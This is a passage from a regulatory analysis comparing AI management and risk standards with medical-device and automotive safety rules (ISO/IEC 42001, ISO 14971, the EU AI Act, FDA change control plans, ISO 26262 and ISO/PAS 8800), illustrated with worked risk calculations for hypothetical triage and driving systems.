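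The two kinds of standard differ more over fundamental rights. Suppose a tool sorts hospital scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first, and it ranks scans from older machines slightly lower. The clinics with older machines mostly serve one ethnic minority. If radiologists still read every scan in time, nobody is injured, and the maker may have nothing to record in its ISO 14971 file. Under the AI draft, the maker would still have to consider whether the tool discriminates. If the delays injured patients, both standards would cover the harm.

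Harm to rights is also difficult to put on a medical severity scale. In CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the public draft of EN 18286, severity includes how many people are harmed, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether it affects children. The draft doesn't require severity to be expressed as a number. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard for the maker to assess a design change that would prevent several strokes a year but make waiting times less fair.

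### Who decides what is acceptable

Standards for organisations and standards for products differ on whether a company can group its risks. Under ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to organisations, a company can assess its AI systems one by one or in groups. ISO 14971, which applies to products, requires a risk management file for the particular device, so the maker can't average the risk of a dangerous product with that of several harmless ones.

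In the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC covers the two levels in separate clauses, one for risks to the working of the quality system, such as a shortage of qualified staff, and the other for risks from each AI system. It warns readers in a note not to confuse them, which seems sensible because the clause titles differ by only a few words.

Under all of these standards, including both ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC 42001, the company itself decides how much residual risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and the draft of EN 18228 contains the same words.

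The medical standard constrains the decision more tightly. The maker must consider the state of the art, meaning what the field currently accepts as good practice. *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023) explains that top management must set a policy for the criteria for acceptable risk, which should cover regulations, international standards, the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns. For example, a maker whose competitors miss one urgent finding in 2,000 would have trouble defending a limit of one in 200.

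The standards also differ on what happens when a risk exceeds the criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 lets managers accept the remaining risk and sets no limit on when they can do so. Under ISO 14971, the maker can't accept the risk on a manager's approval alone and must look for further ways to reduce it. If none is practicable, the maker can try to show that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. If it can't, the risk remains unacceptable unless it changes the device or its intended use.

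The draft of EN 18228 follows the medical model and is more detailed, with separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The details could still change, as the German public comment period on the draft closed on 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

### Continual improvement and controlled designs

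Clause 10.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to improve its AI management system continually. Clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 requires a device maker to review, verify and approve a design change before putting it into effect, and to validate it where appropriate. Punyam, a consultancy, says ISO 13485 replaces ISO 9001's emphasis on continual improvement with an emphasis on regulatory requirements and effective processes.

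Suppose radiologists report in March that the scan tool often overlooks small brain bleeds, and the engineers have a better model by April. The AI team wants to release it immediately, while the quality team wants two months of testing. The people involved might well describe this as a clash between the two standards.

The clauses are compatible. Clause 10.1 applies to the management system, not the model, and sets no deadline. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the maker to control planned changes. The maker can improve its management system in April by adding small bleeds to its test plan, then release the new model in June. In the meantime, it can warn hospitals about the fault or suspend the tool. The delay may still harm patients if the old model stays in use, so the maker has to weigh that harm against the risk of releasing a poorly tested model, which neither clause settles.

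The tension is greater for a model that keeps learning while hospitals use it, because the approved design soon stops matching the one in use. Draft EN 18286 lets a provider describe and test expected changes in advance, and the United States has a system for agreeing changes to medical devices in advance. The draft is less clear about improving the quality system itself, because clause 4.1 requires continual improvement but clause 10.3 only recommends it.

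### Words and clause numbers that don't match

"Validation" is probably the easiest word to misread. Machine-learning engineers use a validation dataset to compare versions of a model and adjust its settings, while for device makers validation means showing that the finished device suits its intended use. "We validated the model on 5,000 scans" could describe either. A good score on the engineers' dataset is weak evidence about the finished device, because the engineers chose the version that did well on it. CEN-CENELEC clarified in a note added to the draft of EN 18286 that validation as a procedure is not directly related to validation datasets.

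"Deployer" has at least two meanings. Under the AI Act, the hospital is the deployer of the scan tool. This is different from a "user" under the medical devices regulation, which Chakraborty and Setty note is an individual who operates the device, such as a radiologist. ISO/IEC 42001 lists "AI deployers" among AI producers, alongside developers and designers, and "AI users" among AI customers, so the hospital looks more like a customer under that standard. If a contract requires "the deployer" to monitor the tool without defining the term, the hospital might assume that the firm that installed it is responsible.

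ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define "AI system" differently. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard, which refers to human-defined objectives. The AI Act also includes systems with implicit objectives. The Johner Institute warns that different definitions of "risk" and "AI system" could confuse staff, and that the Act and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in scope. A company should check the Act's definition before it uses its ISO/IEC 42001 inventory as a list of regulated products.

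The clause numbers don't match either. ISO 13485 keeps the eight-clause layout of ISO 9001:2008, while ISO/IEC 42001 uses the newer ten-clause layout. ComplianceOnline's *ISO 9001:2015 QMS to ISO 13485:2016 Upgrade Instructions/Checklist* compares the two layouts. In the newer layout, clause 6 covers planning and clause 7 covers support. In ISO 13485, clause 6 covers resource management and clause 7 covers product realization, which includes design and production. The draft of EN 18286 mixes the two layouts, with ten clauses and several headings that match ISO 13485.

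A cross-reference table solves most of these problems, but deciding where to put risk is harder. In the newer layout, the planning clause covers risks to the organisation's own system. ISO 13485 deals with risk mainly under product realization. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' medical guidance, a maker can meet some of the requirements there by applying ISO 14971. A company that merges the two systems may be tempted to put every risk in one register with one scoring scale.

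### One missed finding, two ratings

A calculation shows how that could go wrong. All the figures are illustrative. The scan-triage tool misses an urgent finding in 0.2% of reads, and 5% of those misses lead to serious harm because treatment comes too late. The probability of serious harm per read is:

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If hospitals use the tool for 200,000 reads a year, it misses 400 urgent findings and about 20 patients suffer serious harm.

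Now suppose the maker enters this in its company risk register, which scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A probability of 1 in 10,000 seems low, so the likelihood score is 2. Serious injury has an impact score of 4. The product is 8 out of 25, and the company calls anything from 5 to 11 "moderate". Managers accept the risk and agree to review it next year.

The financial risk could also be rated moderate. If a fifth of the injured patients claim compensation and each claim costs €100,000, the maker expects to pay €400,000 a year. With sales of €20 million, that is 2% of revenue, which many companies would consider manageable. A register with only this entry wouldn't meet ISO/IEC 42001, because the company also has to assess consequences for individuals, but the risk to patients was rated moderate too.

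The rating depends heavily on how the company describes the event. The likelihood that one read leads to serious harm is tiny, but the likelihood that at least one patient suffers serious harm during the year is almost 100%. If the company uses the yearly description, likelihood scores 5, the total rises to 20 and the risk for the same tool becomes "high". An auditor could object that the two scores aren't comparable, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify which description to use.

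The maker would assess the same fault differently in its product file. If the file's criteria class serious injury at 1 in 10,000 uses or more as unacceptable without further controls, the maker has to act. It could make the tool flag more scans as urgent, which might halve the misses and reduce the expected cases to 10 a year. It would also have to check whether the extra false alarms push some urgent scans further down the queue, because ISO 14971 requires makers to consider risks that their controls create.

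The comparison makes the tool look slightly worse than it is, since urgent scans also wait too long in hospitals without one. If reading scans in order of arrival led to 60 such cases a year and using the tool led to 20, the tool would prevent 40. The maker could use this reduction in a benefit-risk analysis if it had no practicable way to reduce the misses further. It couldn't skip looking for improvements just because the tool was better than no tool.

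ISO 14971 doesn't guarantee the stricter result either, because the maker also wrote the product criteria and could have chosen a lenient limit. It would then have to justify that limit by reference to the state of the art, which is harder than justifying a colour rating on a company risk chart.

### Could the register use the medical criteria?

A good reply to this example is that a well-run AI management system would include the product criteria. A note to clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 says that the organisation should first adopt a view of risk suited to its context, such as the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Another note lets the organisation require a separate safety assessment as part of its risk management. Annex D calls integration with general or sector-specific management standards "essential" and says that an AI management system can support work under ISO 13485 and IEC 62304.

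The maker could add one sentence to its AI risk criteria saying that the limits in the ISO 14971 file apply to any injury to a patient. The register would then show the missed findings as unacceptable until the maker had controlled them. The cost of claims would have its own entry, where a moderate rating would do no harm.

This reply shows that the standards can work together, but not that companies will use them that way. In ISO standards, notes don't add requirements, and Annex D is informative, so a company could ignore all of this guidance and still conform. An auditor would have a stronger argument from clause 5.2, which requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A device maker that calls a risk moderate in one file and unacceptable in another will struggle to explain how it honours that commitment. But the auditor has to see both files to notice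 the conflict, and an audit limited to the AI management system may not include the product file.

The reply also works only for companies that have product criteria to import. A device maker can turn to ISO 14971 and years of practice with similar devices, but the maker of a hiring tool has no comparable sector standard. EN 18228 should eventually give it a process, but the draft sets no acceptable levels, so the company would still have to set its own limit on unfair rejections.

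## How do the two fit together in medical software?

Medical software is probably where the two kinds of standard combine most easily. Device makers already run a quality system and keep a risk file for each product, and EU law lets them build the AI Act's requirements into both. They still have substantial work to add, mainly on training data, event logs and fundamental rights. The hardest practical question is what happens when a maker retrains a model after approval, and the United States answers it more clearly than the EU.

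### From the quality system to the software

ISO 13485 covers the whole company. It requires the maker of the triage tool for referral letters to write procedures for design, purchasing, complaints and corrections, and to keep records showing that staff followed them. It also requires a process for managing risk, and device makers commonly use ISO 14971 for that.

In the tool's ISO 14971 risk file, the maker lists hazards, such as a letter about suspected cancer landing in the routine queue, and works out how each could injure someone. For risks that are too high, the maker first tries to change the design, then adds protective measures, and relies on warnings and training last. So it should consider sending every letter that mentions certain symptoms straight to a nurse before relying on a caution in the manual. After release, the maker updates the file with what it learns from hospitals.

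IEC 62304 covers the software itself, from planning and testing to fixing faults after release. Manufacturers who follow it produce a development plan, requirements, design documents, test records and a list of known faults. The amount of documentation depends on the software's safety class. Roughly, software is in class A if its failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Class B software needs a documented architecture, and class C also needs a detailed design for each unit of code.

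When choosing the class, the maker has to assume that the software will fail. The triage tool is therefore class C if a misplaced letter could lead to a patient's death, even if the tool misplaces only one in 10,000. The maker can argue for a lower class if something outside the software reliably prevents the harm, such as a nurse who reads every letter within two days.

These steps suit conventional code better than a neural network. An engineer can compare a detailed design with the code that implements it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no design document explains why it will misread one letter and not another. The maker has to rely mostly on testing with realistic letters, and IEC 62304 doesn't specify how many letters to use or whose they should be.

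The second edition of IEC 62304 will probably not change this much. It was still a draft in late October, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), so makers can't yet claim conformity with it. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gives late 2026 as the earliest likely publication date. The draft widens the scope from medical devices to health software in general and replaces the three classes with two levels. As NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains, level I corresponds to class A and level II to classes B and C, so some makers of class B software could face more work. Slides published by Qualio mention new requirements for planning AI work, but in a Jama Software webinar, Christian Kaestner, one of the drafters, explains why AI won't be a significant part of the new edition. All of these companies sell products or services to device makers, so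 they have some reason to make the revision sound urgent.

A separate guide, AAMI/BSI 34971, gives more help with machine learning. BSI and AAMI, the American association for medical instrumentation, published it in 2023 to help makers apply ISO 14971. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds no requirements, but it describes hazards that a maker of conventional devices might overlook, including unsuitable data, bias, models that change in use and users who trust the model too much. For example, if nurses learn that the triage tool is usually right, they may stop reading the letters it ranks low, and the maker would then lose the safeguard that justified a lower software class.

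### How device class decides what is high-risk

MDCG 2025-6 is the main EU guidance on combining the two laws. It is a set of answers that the Medical Device Coordination Group wrote with the Artificial Intelligence Board (MDCG, 2025). Representatives of the member states sit on both groups. The answers aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the laws mean, but notified bodies will probably follow the guidance.

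A medical AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment under device law. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need this assessment. Class I devices, which carry the least risk, need it only if they are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments. Laboratory tests need it unless they are non-sterile and in the lowest class, A. Devices that hospitals make for their own use do not need it if they meet certain conditions.

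Most medical AI falls into the high-risk group. The EU medical devices regulation generally puts software in class IIa or higher if doctors use its output to decide on diagnosis or treatment. The triage tool affects when a specialist sees a patient, so its maker would have trouble arguing for class I.

Device class determines whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk, but high-risk status doesn't raise the device's class. This spares makers a second classification dispute. It also means that a decision under device law, possibly made for reasons unrelated to AI, determines whether most of the AI Act's requirements apply.

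The Act has another route to high-risk status, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage. MDCG wrote that if a device qualifies through both routes, the procedure in device law takes precedence. A class I device with a listed use would still be high-risk, but its maker could usually assess it without a notified body. Devices that are not high-risk must still follow the Act's bans on certain practices and, where relevant, its transparency rules.

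These classes are easy to confuse. The triage tool could be class IIa under EU device law, class C under IEC 62304 and class II in the United States. A manager can infer very little about the product's software documentation from the label "class II" alone.

### One technical file for two laws

The MDCG "strongly encouraged" makers to integrate the two sets of requirements. The maker of the triage tool can extend its ISO 13485 system and write a single technical file for both laws. Its risk file can include discrimination alongside delayed treatment, and its test report can cover both clinical performance and robustness.

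The notified body also does one combined assessment, checking the AI Act's requirements as part of the procedure for the device's class. This avoids having two outside bodies review the same software and ask for different changes.

The combined assessment may be less thorough than it sounds, because for devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies audit the quality system but read the technical files of only a sample of products. Before issuing a certificate, they must examine at least one representative device in each category for class IIa, and in each narrower group of similar devices for class IIb. MDCG confirmed that the same sampling rules apply to AI. If the triage tool's maker sells five class IIa products in one category, the notified body could examine one of the others first and leave the triage tool's training data for a later audit. This can't happen if the company has only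 one product, because the notified body has to examine that product's file.

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) agrees that makers don't need parallel systems, but warns that a device file doesn't satisfy the AI Act just because both laws use the same headings. OpenRegulatory sells document templates, so it benefits if companies find gaps in their files. Its warning still fits MDCG's answers, which support roughly this division:

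| Duty | Under device law | Under the AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical evaluation | Evidence of safety, performance and clinical benefit | No separate clinical evaluation | Same |
| Assessment procedure | Depends on device class | Follows device law | Same |
| Quality system | Procedures for safe, effective devices | Procedures for data, logs and other AI matters | Extended |
| Risk management | Health and safety | Also fundamental rights | Extended |
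| Data | Clinical evidence must represent the patients | Quality and bias checks on training, validation and test data | Extended |
| Human oversight | Safe, usable design | People must be able to understand and oversee the system | Extended |
| Monitoring after sale | Safety and performance | Also continued AI Act compliance and interactions with other AI systems | Extended |
| Event logs | No general duty | Automatic logs over the system's lifetime | New |
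| Discrimination without injury | Outside the definition of risk | Examine and reduce it | New |

### What the additions mean for the triage tool

Under device law, the maker mainly has to show that the finished product works for the patients it serves. The AI Act also covers the data used to build it. Suppose the maker trained the tool on letters from three city hospitals, then tested it on letters from all over the country and got good results. Those results might satisfy a clinical reviewer, but under the AI Act the maker would also have to consider whether the training letters were sufficiently representative and what biases they could have introduced.

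Training data matters even when a tool tests well, partly because tests contain few examples of rare situations. If only 12 test letters concern patients from remote islands, a perfect score on them is weak evidence that the tool handles such letters well. If the training data contained none, that would be a reason to collect more. But when a tool is built on another company's language model, the maker can examine only the data it added itself.

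Human oversight overlaps more with existing practice. MDCG treats oversight partly as a risk control and applies the same order of priority as ISO 14971, with safe design first and safety information last. It also points out that an override can be dangerous. For example, a highly autonomous surgical robot shouldn't let someone interrupt a critical step if that would leave the patient at risk. The right amount of human control therefore depends on the device, and a stop button isn't always enough or desirable.

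A nurse using the triage tool might be able to move any letter up the queue. This would be poor oversight if the nurse only looks at the top of the list, because the dangerous mistakes are urgent letters ranked near the bottom. The maker could have the software send a random sample of low-ranked letters for human review, which would also help estimate how many urgent letters the software misses.

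The AI Act's clearest addition to device law is logging. Device law makes products traceable through the supply chain, so that a maker can find every copy of a faulty device. The Act also makes the system's behaviour traceable. A useful log for the triage tool would record the model version, the rank it gave each letter and any change a nurse made. After a complaint about a delay, the maker could find out whether the software or the hospital caused it. MDCG also expects logs to help makers notice biases they missed before sale. But the logs would contain patients' health information, so the maker and the hospital also have to limit who can read them and how long they keep them.

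### A bias that injures nobody

A hypothetical case shows how correcting an unfair result can create a risk of injury. A triage tool handles 100,000 referrals a year, including 2,000 urgent ones, and misses 10 of those. For minor conditions, patients from one ethnic minority wait 26 days on average, while other patients with the same conditions wait 20. Doctors review the cases and find no patient whose health suffered from the extra six days.

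As with the scan tool that ranked images from older machines lower, ISO 14971 doesn't require the maker to act, because the delay injures nobody. AAMI/BSI 34971 could help the maker find the bias but wouldn't add a duty to act on it. The AI Act requires the maker to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The maker may need data on patients' ethnicity to measure the gap, and an exception in the Act allows it to process such data under strict conditions.

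Suppose the maker has two possible fixes. Adjusting the scores would almost close the gap within a week, but the tool would then miss 14 urgent letters a year instead of 10. Collecting more letters from the affected patients and retraining the model would take six months and wouldn't increase the number of misses. If 5% of missed letters lead to serious harm, the quick fix would cause:

4 × 0.05 = 0.2 additional serious injuries a year, or one every five years

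ISO 14971 applies to the quick fix even though it didn't apply to the bias, because the maker has to assess the risks that a design change creates. The EU medical devices regulation also requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The maker would struggle to defend the extra injuries when a safer fix is available. The AI Act doesn't require the fastest fix, so the maker can satisfy both laws by retraining the model and asking hospitals to review the affected letters by hand in the meantime.

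The case is much harder if retraining doesn't work, because the maker would then have to choose between longer waits for a minority and more injuries overall. The two laws don't strictly contradict each other, since the maker could comply with both by withdrawing the tool. But withdrawal could leave every patient worse off if the hospital's staff miss more urgent letters than the tool does. MDCG lists fundamental rights beside health and safety but doesn't offer a way to weigh days of waiting against injuries. The maker will have to make that judgement and explain it to a notified body whose experience is mostly with physical harm.

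American device law treats bias as a matter of safety and effectiveness. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that developers must train AI on data that reflects the people who will use the device or be served by it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would therefore have good reason to object if the tool missed urgent letters from one group more often than from others. It is less clear that device law would give the FDA grounds to act on a six-day difference that affects nobody's health, although US discrimination laws might apply.

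### A model retrained after approval

The maker may want to retrain the triage tool every year, because doctors' habits and medical vocabulary change. Under the AI Act, an unplanned retraining could be a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. MDCG noted that this applies even if only the hospital that already has the system will use the new version.

Under device law's separate test, the maker needs its notified body's approval for a change to a certified device if the change could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. OpenRegulatory advises makers to apply both tests to every change. A retrained model could be as accurate as its predecessor but make waiting times less fair, which might matter under the AI Act and not under device law.

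In the EU, the maker of a system that continues to learn after sale can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in the technical file and having the notified body check them at the start. MDCG wrote that changes within this plan are not substantial modifications and shouldn't count as changes to the certified device under device law either. This is a fairly generous reading, because it uses a provision of the AI Act to waive an approval requirement in another law.

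How far the reading extends is also unclear. If a maker retrains the triage tool in its own offices and sends hospitals a new version each year, the tool doesn't learn by itself in use. The Act's definition of substantial modification should still exclude this yearly update if the original assessment covered it. But MDCG discussed device law only for systems that continue to learn, so a cautious notified body could ask to approve each new version.

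The United States settled this point more explicitly in December 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the main US device law. The section lets makers make changes without a new application if the changes follow a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain, and covers both automatic learning and updates that people prepare and release. The current version is from August 2025.

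A plan has three parts. The first is the description of modifications, which for the triage tool could cover yearly retraining on new letters for the same purpose. The second is the modification protocol, which would explain how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, with limits that each new version has to meet. The third is the impact assessment, which would cover the benefits and risks of the changes, such as the risk that the model improves in large hospitals but gets worse in small ones. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so the plan can't be a general permission to improve the product.

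The test limits can require a lot of data. Suppose the maker promises, with 95% confidence, that each new version will miss fewer than 1 urgent letter in 200. A model that misses exactly 1 in 200 has a 0.995ⁿ chance of getting through *n* urgent letters without a miss. The maker therefore needs enough letters that:

0.995ⁿ < 0.05, which gives n ≥ 598

If the model missed one urgent letter in the test, the maker would need about 950 urgent letters instead of 598. If 2% of referrals are urgent, finding 598 urgent letters means collecting about 30,000 referrals. Making the same promise for a minority that makes up a tenth of patients would take about 300,000 referrals. The FDA also recommends keeping test data separate from the data used to build the model and generally collecting it from different sites. A small company may be able to afford the testing needed to promise good average performance,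 but not good performance for every group.

The main differences between the two systems are these:

| Point | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan | Notified body | FDA |
| Automatic learning | Covered | Covered |
| Retraining by the maker | Probably covered under the AI Act; less clear under device law | Covered |
| Changes outside the plan | Separate tests under the AI Act and device law | New application if the change is significant enough under device law |
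| Detailed guidance | Still to come | Available since December 2024 |

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart in the American guidance for deciding when a change still needs a new application. For example, if the maker extended the triage tool to children's referrals without having planned for it, the change would probably need a new application.

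Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small, unreviewed changes could gradually lower the standard for later devices.

Change plans are still fairly rare. A notice in Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* reports about 107 US devices with authorised plans. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices in total. The figures come from different dates and some of the 107 may not use AI, but plans probably cover fewer than one AI device in ten.

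Europe may end up with something similar. MDCG expected future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The forum finished that work in August with *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out that the document applies to medical software in general. EU authorities could therefore use it for yearly retraining as well as for continuous learning, but they would still have to decide how it fits with the AI Act's concept of a substantial modification.

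### The American quality rule and AI guidance

Since 2 February 2026, the US quality rule for device makers has incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, with some additions. Device makers in the US must therefore follow most of ISO 13485 by law, whereas in Europe following it is a voluntary way to meet the law. AABB, an association for blood and cell therapies, describes the aim in *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) as aligning US rules with international standards and reducing the burden on industry. If a clause of ISO 13485 conflicts with US device law, the law prevails.

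A maker can now use much the same quality system in both markets, but a certificate counts for less in the US. According to the *Quality Management System Regulation*, the FDA doesn't require ISO 13485 certificates, and having one doesn't exempt a company from inspection. The rule is also tied to one edition of ISO 13485, so if ISO revises the standard, the FDA will have to amend the rule before the new text applies in the US. Makers could then have to follow two editions for a while.

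The new rule also lets FDA inspectors read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule kept from them. This could slightly discourage companies from combining their AI and device management systems. If the maker of the triage tool audits its ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 13485 processes together, an inspector who asks for the device audit may also see frank criticism of the company's other AI projects. The maker could write separate reports but would lose some of the savings from a joint audit.

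The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is less settled than its guidance on change plans. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft, published in January 2025, that covers AI devices from design to monitoring after sale. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Neither the draft nor the final version will be binding.

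Regulation of generative AI in medical devices is at an even earlier stage. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it. In August, the FDA asked in a discussion paper how it should assess and monitor such devices (FDA, 2026), and it plans to draft guidance by September 2027. A triage tool built on a large language model would therefore be an early case for the FDA, although it has authorised AI devices since 1995.

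### What integration costs

There are few good figures on the cost of combining the two sets of rules, and neither device makers nor notified bodies seem to have published a well-documented estimate for adding the AI Act's requirements to an existing device system. This is understandable, since the high-risk rules don't apply to devices until August 2028 and most of the relevant standards are unfinished.

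The available claims come from companies with something to sell. The Johner Institute's guess of a person-year or more was for ISO/IEC 42001, which a device maker may not need. OpenRegulatory, which considers one system enough, offers templates and software for running it. Medtech Insight quotes the pathology software maker PathAI as saying that change plans save time and money, but the notice gives no amount, and PathAI has an interest in presenting its own regulatory approach as efficient. Notified bodies would also have an interest, because they charge for assessments.

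Using one quality system and one technical file saves the maker of the triage tool the cost of a second set of procedures and a second outside review. The maker still has to build the logging, document the training data and find someone who understands discrimination law. Those costs would exist even if a single law contained all the requirements, so companies that count them as duplication overstate what better coordination could save. This matters for the proposal to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act, which its supporters defend partly because of cost.

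Small companies will probably pay more for each product, because a maker writes its procedures for data and fundamental rights once but repeats the testing and documentation for every device. A company with ten AI products can spread the cost of the procedures across all of them, while a company whose only product is a triage tool has to recover the full cost from that tool's sales.

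## How do the two fit together in road vehicles?

Horizontal AI standards are less useful to a carmaker than to a device maker, at least for the car itself, because the car industry has its own AI safety document, ISO/PAS 8800, and the AI Act affects cars mainly through vehicle approval law. The sector's own standards are harder to fit together. The oldest covers malfunctioning parts, but a camera system can fail to detect a motorcycle even when every part works as designed.

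### Faults and integrity levels

Suppose a carmaker sells a traffic-jam pilot, which drives the car on motorways at up to 60 km/h while the driver reads. This is Level 3 automation, meaning that the system drives and the driver only has to take over when alerted. At Level 2 and below, the driver must watch the road all the time. BMW has released a Level 3 system of this kind, and *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company assessed its safety.

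ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The carmaker lists potentially dangerous malfunctions and the situations in which they could occur. It then rates each combination for severity of injury (up to S3), exposure to the situation (up to E4) and controllability (up to C3). Controllability is whether people could still avoid the harm, and C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could.

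Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to the strictest, D. The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result as long as each is at least 1. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

If a malfunction stops the pilot from braking for a motorcycle, the carmaker might choose S3 because the rider could die, E4 because slow traffic is normal in a jam, and C3 because the driver is reading:

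3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives level D

If an attentive driver could almost always brake in time, controllability would be C1, the total would be 8 and the level would be B. The level determines, among other things, how strictly the carmaker must test the software and how rarely the hardware may fail.

ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers specified. But as Werling and colleagues point out, if nobody wrote a requirement for the car to slow down on bad roads, hitting a pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction, so the standard leads to no safety measure against it.

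They also criticise the standard for expecting engineers to resolve every error they find. Engineers can fix a wiring fault, but if the requirement is to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre, enough testing will always turn up a case in which current sensors fail.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when a function isn't good enough, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The carmaker looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun behind a motorcycle. It can then improve the camera, add a radar or prevent the pilot from switching on in those conditions. It also has to use simulation and road tests to search for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of, and continue the search once the car is on sale.

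The two standards cover fairly separate hazards when a driver is watching. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that could steer the car out of its lane. Drivers couldn't control a violent pull on the steering wheel, so that hazard is level D, but a simple limit on steering force prevents it without relying on a camera. Most drivers would correct a gentle drift, so it usually needs no integrity level. For the drift, ISO 21448 leads to a performance target, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, which the carmaker can check in road tests.

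This division doesn't work for the traffic-jam pilot. Its driver isn't watching, so the camera has to meet strict requirements for both faults and performance. Werling and colleagues found that large parts of the two sets of activities were identical or could be combined. They report that overlapping standards cause redundant work and, in some cases, could leave responsibility unclear where one standard ends and another begins. This duplication is entirely within the car sector, so it would remain without the horizontal AI standards.

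### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a type of document that needs less agreement than a full international standard. It extends ISO 26262 to cover AI malfunctions and ISO 21448 to cover AI that performs too poorly. It does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, which the carmaker must do under the other standards.

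For the traffic-jam pilot, the carmaker would start with a safety requirement for the vehicle, such as braking in time for a motorcycle. It would turn this into measurable requirements for the camera's neural network and define the roads, weather and light in which the network has to meet them. The dataset needs its own requirements, design and checks. An engineer checking it might find that it contains plenty of motorcycles but hardly any at dusk.

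The carmaker also chooses an architecture that limits the damage when the network is wrong. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one option, a separate monitor that checks an AI component while it runs and puts the system into a safe state when it detects a failure. Engineers can verify the monitor under ISO 26262 even if they can't fully verify the AI. This works best when the dangerous behaviour is easy to recognise, such as excessive steering force. To detect that a camera has missed a motorcycle, the monitor needs another way to detect the motorcycle.

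Finally, the carmaker writes an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the AI is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The carmaker has to review the argument periodically while the cars are on the road. The document also covers retraining the model and approving the new version.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets no general limit on how often an AI system may be wrong. It explains that applications of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptable risk. Horizontal standards leave thresholds to the company for much the same reason, but under ISO/PAS 8800 the company has to defend its choice in an argument about a specific vehicle system.

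The document applies to more than cameras. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it for an AI system that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. Because that system involves no complex sensors, it needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the document applies if the AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function, which a program that recommends music normally wouldn't.

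### Why a missed frame is not a hardware failure

At level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. If a million cars each use the traffic-jam pilot for 100 hours a year, the target allows about one such failure a year across the fleet.

Now suppose the camera network takes 10 frames a second and misses an object that is in view in 1 of every 10,000 frames:

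10 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000 = 3.6 missed frames per hour

This is 360 million times the hardware target, but the two figures refer to different events, so the ratio does not measure how dangerous the camera is. The hardware target covers failures that defeat a safety goal, such as braking for traffic ahead. A missed frame causes a delay of a tenth of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres, and the next frame will usually show the object again.

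To get from missed frames to dangerous events, the carmaker needs to know how often the misses last long enough to matter. Suppose that 1 missed frame in 10,000 starts a gap of at least a second, that 1 gap in 100 occurs when the car needs to brake for the object, and that the radar also misses the object in 1 of 100 such cases. The rate of dangerous events is then:

3.6 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

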